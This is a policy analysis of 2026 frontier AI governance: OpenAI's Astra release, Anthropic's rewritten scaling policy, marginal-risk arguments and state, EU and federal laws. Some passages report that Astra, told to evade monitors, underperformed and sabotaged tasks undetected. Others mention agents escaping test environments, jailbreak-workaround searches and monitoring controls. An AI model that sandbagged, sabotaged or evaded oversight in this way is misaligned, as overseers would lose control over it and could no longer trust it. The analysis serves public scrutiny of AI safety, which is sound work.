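Other tests covered the whole system. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips for one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards. The search found some new workarounds, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms also looked for workarounds, and they had more information than ordinary users would have about how the safeguards blocked them. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help a workaround unlocks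 and how much it weakens the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential Safeguards Report, and the company's leaders then made the final judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card contains only a public summary of that report. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but outsiders cannot check whether the full report supports the decision.

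*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk was vague enough to suit any level of dangerous capability. OpenAI used the same phrase to justify releasing Astra. It protected Astra much more than it had earlier models, but outsiders cannot judge from that wording whether it did enough for a Critical model or only more than it had done for a High one.

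### Criticism of the release

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, mostly accepts the Critical rating but finds some of OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment unjustified. It questions whether some of Astra's better behaviour in tests is good news or a warning sign, since Astra might, for example, have recognised the tests.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to expand on their limits. In the new text, OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in the tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

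The monitoring can also miss sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions in these tests and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the safeguards against a misaligned Astra rely partly on reading its reasoning, and this became harder at the same time as the model's hacking ability reached Critical.

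People who defend computer systems had the opposite complaint, because strict safeguards also block some of their work. Defenders build demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous and how urgently to fix it. On tasks that involved building one, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A security team without Daybreak Blue lost most of this help, while attackers could still look for other tools. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to loosen them as it learned to target them better.

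A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own commitments when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August the company promised to revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release and to better reflect what future models could do. Axios reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

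As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its legal compliance document from May (OpenAI, 2026) keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and in late September the company was still working on formal rules for training runs.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing products and safeguards. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November and a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads on 9 November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors could have given an independent opinion on the Critical standard in August, but the programme started more than two months after Astra's release.

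OpenAI published the fullest account of the new safeguards on 18 November, in its document on managing risk from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. The August rule, by contrast, gave staff up to 30 minutes to check a serious alarm. The 35-second limit starts only when someone gives the order, so a slow decision could still leave a model running for much longer.

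These rules are more specific than anything in the 2025 framework, and they address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI did not present the November document as a replacement for the framework, so the framework still appears to apply, including its instruction to halt development of a Critical model until a Critical standard exists. Readers have to piece that standard together from the posts and the system card that OpenAI has published since August.

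## Whether a developer's decision should depend on its rivals

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow for this, so the safeguards they require can depend on what competitors do. Whether a rival's model is a good reason for a developer to release its own depends on which kind of risk the developer is trying to limit.

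### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the chance that it contributes to a given harm with safeguards in place, whether or not people could have got the same help elsewhere. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. Anthropic uses both in its Risk Reports. It describes marginal risk analysis as the argument that its own systems matter less given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

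The two measures can give opposite results for the same model. In a hypothetical example, up to five companies offer models that are equally good at helping with a biological attack and have equally weak safeguards.

| Companies offering such a model | Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack | Added by the latest company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
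| 3 | 4.8% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.1 points |

If attackers use the five models equally, each model has roughly a 1% chance per year of contributing to an attack. But if one company withdrew its model, most of the attackers using it would switch to another, and the total chance of an attack would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A company that accepts a risk of up to 0.5% would therefore have to hold its model back if it measured absolute risk, but could release it if it measured marginal risk.

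All five companies can make the marginal argument, and each would be right about its own model. Their marginal risks add up to 0.5 points, but the five models together add 4.9 points. The other 4.4 points don't appear in any company's marginal analysis, even though the companies could remove nearly all of the risk by acting together.

The marginal answer also depends on timing. The first company to release adds 3.9 points, but once four rivals have followed, the same model adds only 0.1. The calculation also takes the rivals' models as given, although a release may have made them arrive sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

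The marginal argument is much weaker for loss of control. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can try another, but keeping one model under control doesn't make a rival's model more likely to escape. Suppose each of five companies runs a model with an independent 1% chance per year of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one company shuts its model down. Each model's marginal risk is therefore almost as large as its absolute risk.

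### Anthropic's case for changing its promises

Anthropic gave its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly in the policy itself and partly in Anthropic's announcement of it. The argument has five premises:

1. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
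3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and expects that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.
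5. Help from governments and rivals was not coming soon. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade them, but the results were ambiguous, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic concluded that it should promise only what it can do whatever other developers do, and recommend the rest to the whole industry. It rejected keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

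The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes something that Anthropic itself said had not happened yet, and its likelihood depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI paused some work alone in August 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it paused again in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it remained one of the leading developers. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a pause of a year or more.

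The third premise is the most doubtful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If that is right, a company that stopped training stronger models would still have plenty to study. The premise has some force because the company would lose revenue, and perhaps staff and influence, but the loss would be more commercial than scientific.

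The fourth premise is a good reason not to promise a safeguard that nobody can build yet, but it doesn't justify training a model that needs the safeguard, since a company could wait instead. Anthropic needs the premises about its rivals to justify going ahead.

Events have weakened the fifth. When Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), though a favourable response is still far from a pause.

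### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in an assessment for GovAI, a research organisation, that this implied the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk that low. The new policy omits the wording. Anthropic also dropped a duty that applied once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, which was to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

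The implied promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

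Williams and Freund therefore see the rewrite partly as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax. It now plans for weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

In return Anthropic added its Risk Reports and its roadmap of safety goals, along with some duties that apply when it relies on marginal risk. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, Anthropic must publish:

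- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. In the invented example, each of the five companies would have to report the absolute risk of roughly 1% as well as the marginal risk of 0.1 points. This would tell readers that the risk was high but would not reduce it.

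### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic keeps three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
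| All its close rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

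Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead applies only until rivals catch up. If it were nine months ahead and needed 15 months to build adequate safeguards, it could resume after about nine months, before the safeguards were ready.

These commitments have become more relevant since Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026. But it would be difficult to show that no other developer will soon have a model that meets the threshold. In September Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. The commitment about careful rivals also doesn't apply if even one leading company is careless.

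The most likely situation may be that several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, only its general statement that it would consider a pause. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that don't depend on what competitors do.

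### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also has an exit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
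- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This resembles Anthropic's old policy, because OpenAI starts from its full requirements and needs a reason to lower them. The condition about overall risk is a test of marginal risk, so it offers little protection once several dangerous models are available. In the invented example, the fifth company could argue that 0.1 points is not a meaningful increase.

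The last condition is more useful because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its most careless rival, though the margin could be small. If one company blocked 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could block 20% and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, one company's careless release could eventually lower safeguards across the industry to just above that company's level.

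Outsiders would know from the public acknowledgement if OpenAI used the clause. OpenAI based its public case for releasing Astra on the model's own safeguards, not on this argument.

### Broken trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, is one of the firmest critics of Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A discussion of Mowshowitz's post quotes this remark, and a reader there asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

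Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it couldn't later abandon.

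Some of that impression came from Anthropic's own employees. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Williams and Freund also find that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

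Karnofsky's reply therefore answers the charge that Anthropic broke the terms of its policy, but not the charge that it benefited when people read the policy as a stronger promise than it was. People who chose to work for the company, or trusted it more than its competitors, may have relied on the promise without knowing that the policy allowed an exit. They now have less reason to rely on the commitments that replaced that promise.

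Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, argues that the old promises were badly designed. In his view, the implied promise to pause distorted the company's incentives and planning, for example by discouraging staff from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. He says the change was not a response to high catastrophic risk from the models of the time.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exit, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

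Anthropic could also have dropped the promise and made stricter commitments of other kinds. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would depend on what rivals do, and both would burden the company far less than a long pause.

### Effects on regulators and other companies

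A pause by a leading company would have been a believable warning because it would have been expensive. Williams and Freund think it might have prompted others to act, whereas a report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. They also point out that if only joint action can solve the problem, then by Anthropic's own logic it must press harder for regulation. In March 2026 they judged that it was not doing enough.

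Anthropic could reply that its evidence was too ambiguous to make a pause persuasive, and that it would use its reports to publicise the gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. It has since pressed harder, with Amodei proposing legislation in November that would include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI progress. Much of his case rests on events after the rewrite, especially the Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of AI research, so the rewrite may have contributed little to this push.

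The other worry is that competitors will weaken their promises to pause, as Anthropic did, without publishing Risk Reports in exchange. By February 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it. If the company that started the practice calls a promise to pause unrealistic, the others can weaken theirs too. Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguards works against this. OpenAI has not clearly loosened its practices since February. It paused work and added new rules for training, but it has yet to publish the rewrite of its framework.

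A more basic disagreement is over whether careful companies should be at the front at all. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If even the best company's safeguards are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

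### Proposals for a common referee

If every company's caution depends on its rivals, someone has to set a standard for all of them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the heads of three leading developers each proposed an oversight body modelled on an existing one.

| Proposed by | Model | Referee | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The agency that regulates US aviation | A federal agency | Blocks a model's release, from the start |
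| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews before release, which could become a condition of market access |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Certifies countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

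Of the three versions, only Amodei's would immediately solve the problem in the invented example, because a single agency could stop all five American companies at once. That agency could not stop foreign developers. Altman's version might eventually cover them, but countries would have to agree to join.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because limits can't be trusted unless someone can verify them. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to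 believe that AI could not be built safely.

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A slower race could help the leader keep its lead, which is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

The US government initially left most of the work to companies. On 29 September President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves".

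### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

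Constantin reports that the proposal has two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Every developer would bear the burden of proof at the same point, so a careful one would not fall behind by waiting.

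OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls the score its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores the week before.

A single number would make rivals easier to compare if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. But perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers. Further training or new tools can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would still need dangerous-capability evaluations to find out what a model below the limit could do.

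OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A strict version of this rule might already affect its own products, since Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. But the company does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The description fits a threshold with no number, but it is less fair to the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, which could restrain companies if an independent party judged the evidence.

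### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law may prevent companies from making such an agreement by themselves, because a promise by rivals to hold back their best products could look like an attempt to limit competition. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

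An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that even perceived legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading AI company that expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If several companies take that position, each may wait for the others to act first, and they may be afraid to discuss acting together. A government could avoid this by imposing the same limit on all of them, since they would then not need to make a deal with each other.

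## What the law requires after a worrying result

No government had set a common limit of this kind by early December 2026. Laws in California and the European Union do impose duties related to dangerous-capability tests, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further. The table lists four legal designs, starting with the one that links test results to decisions most loosely.

| Design | Effect of a worrying result | Closest laws and bills |
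|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy and follow it | The developer must do what its own policy says | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
| Report results | The public or an authority finds out | Parts of both state laws; the FRONTIER Act, a pending US bill that adds emergency orders |
| Show that the risk is acceptable | The developer holds the model back until it meets criteria set in advance | The EU's AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice; the SAFE AI Act, a US draft in which the government sets the standards |
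| Obtain permission | The model stays unreleased unless an authority approves it | The MONITOR Act, a pending US bill |

A hypothetical case shows how much the design matters. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to launch a model in seven days. A late test shows that the model can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen, an ability that crosses a threshold in the company's published policy. The policy requires filters that will take three more weeks to finish, but managers want to launch on time.

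### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and tests capability thresholds, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must then follow that framework. The statute sets no minimum for thresholds or safeguards.

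When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, though it may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

In the invented case, California's SB 53 would require the company to wait for the filters, because its own policy does. But the company could change the policy, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for it. The company could drop the requirement the day before launch and explain the change four weeks later. The public would learn of the test result on launch day, when attackers could also start using the model.

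If the company launched anyway without changing its policy, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the company earns in about 26 minutes.

The test result would not count as a "critical safety incident" either. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report these, but most kinds of incident on its list involve actual harm, such as death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with an earlier federal draft that did not require harm to have occurred. The state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not one that openly gives a good answer in a biology test.

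SB 53 requires companies to follow the rules they have written, so a company with precise rules takes on more legal risk than one with vague rules. If OpenAI's SB 53 framework includes its instruction to halt development of a Critical model, it is a legal question in California whether its partial halt of work on Astra was enough. That question would not arise if the policy had promised only to consider a pause.

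New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows California's design. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed this ban before it took effect. Under the original text, the invented company would have had to defend launching without filters as reasonable, even if it had rewritten its policy.

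Illinois has also enacted a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on this approach. It costs governments little because the companies do the testing and write the rules, but it limits the public's protection to what each company chooses to promise.

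### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply, makes them answer that question before they see the results:

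1. The company sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These include measurable tiers, which it defines at least partly by what a model can do.
2. It tests the model and compares the results with the criteria. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed an ability and its safeguards may fail.
3. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.
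4. If it doesn't, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and then assesses the risk again.

A signatory in the invented case would have to delay its European launch by about three weeks if its criteria matched its policy. It could try to loosen the criteria, but it would have to send the new version to the Commission's AI Office, which could ask whether the company still met its duties under the Act.

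The company itself decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. A company that wanted to launch could decide that half-finished filters were good enough, and the Commission would have to challenge that judgment afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

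### Testing before release in Europe

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to what a company does with a model before releasing it. The question became pressing in autumn 2026, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. TNW reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers such testing.

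Under this broad exemption, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, the exemption covers a hacking test on an unreleased model, even if the test goes badly wrong.

Other parts of the EU's rules suggest that they also cover models before launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen during training. The Act's preamble calls for developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the Commission's guidelines count that life from the start of the main pre-training run. Exempting everything before launch would be hard to reconcile with a duty to manage risk from that point.

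The wider reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the exemption is in the binding text, while the preamble and the guidelines only help to interpret it. If the narrower reading prevails, the Code's promise to continue *development* only when the risk is acceptable will go further than the law requires, and the Commission will struggle to punish a company for breaking that promise. The invented company could then use its model in-house for three weeks without the filters, and European law might not apply until launch day.

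### Bills before the US Congress

None of the federal bills described here is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

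The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of the same subjects.

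According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, as in California, and to undergo a yearly audit. They would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, so a developer might have to report a test result before anyone was hurt.

The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This resembles how Anthropic weighs risks and benefits, except that an outsider would do it. An unfavourable opinion would not by itself stop a release.

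Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that reached this conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days at a time on a full one. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and the company could go to court.

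If the invented company's verifier took two days to reach its conclusion and the full 72 hours to refer it, the Secretary would have two days left before the launch. An order would give the company more than enough time to finish its filters. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day, or $210 million over three weeks, and wilful violations would be crimes. But if the Secretary did nothing, or decided that a model still on the company's own servers posed no *imminent* risk, the launch could go ahead.

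The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

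The draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Under this system, the evaluators would probably have found the invented model's ability before staff began using it, well before the last week. If the model failed the government's standards, changing the company's policy would make no difference. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Until then, the government could do little beyond issuing emergency orders to halt a model, a power it could use almost immediately.

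The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a full licensing system. Outside verifiers would take part in evaluating advanced models, as under the FRONTIER Act, but a developer could not release one without approval. The invented company would therefore need an approval that took the new result into account before it could launch. It would have to wait if the regulator was slow or undecided, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could release the model if the regulator did nothing.

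Other proposals would also give the government power to stop a model. A plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

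*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might have made a model harder to stop.

### Approval without a statute

The US government may already run something close to a licensing system. In early August 2026, the Trump administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR Act as putting the administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

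Nobody outside the arrangement can predict how the invented company would fare under it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Officials might ask for a delay, or accept a promise to finish the filters later. A company that disagreed with the decision, or a critic who thought it too lenient, would have no published standard to appeal to.

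### Arguments about permission before release

Supporters of requiring permission can argue that fines and lawsuits come after a release, when attackers may already have what they need. To deter a company, the risk of a fine also has to outweigh the money it makes by launching early. If the invented company earned an extra $50 million from those three weeks, California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal 2% of that.

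Requiring permission also takes the release decision away from people who profit from it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the government should set binding safety standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for compulsory independent evaluations before models are used, whether inside or outside the companies that develop them. A permission rule would also bind all American developers equally.

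The most practical objection to requiring approval before release is that the regulator may not be able to carry out the reviews. Such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one such proposal. An overstretched agency would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a cursory review.

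The workload may be manageable, though. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that at that scale government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each developer submitted six models a year and a team needed four weeks to review each one, the 30 reviews would take 120 weeks of work. Three teams could handle that if the models arrived at a steady pace. Finding enough skilled people for even three teams would be harder, because the companies under review want to hire the same people.

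More fundamentally, a regulator would rely on the same tests as the companies, and those tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, as they did with Claude Opus 4. The regulator might approve almost nothing if it demanded proof of safety, but it would risk officially endorsing a dangerous model if it accepted weak evidence. A licensing law therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as the precautionary rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

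A rule that requires permission before release also takes effect too late for some risks. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were undergoing internal tests, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The SAFE AI Act draft handles this problem better than a system that covers only releases. But it would involve government staff much more closely in a company's daily work, and if every experiment needed clearance, safety research would slow down along with other work.

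Delay also keeps useful models from biologists and security teams without stopping foreign ones. Officials could also use a licence to reward friendly companies or punish critics. The administration's unpublished framework makes this worry hard to dismiss, but it is at least as strong an argument for a proper statute, with public criteria and a right of appeal, as it is against licensing.

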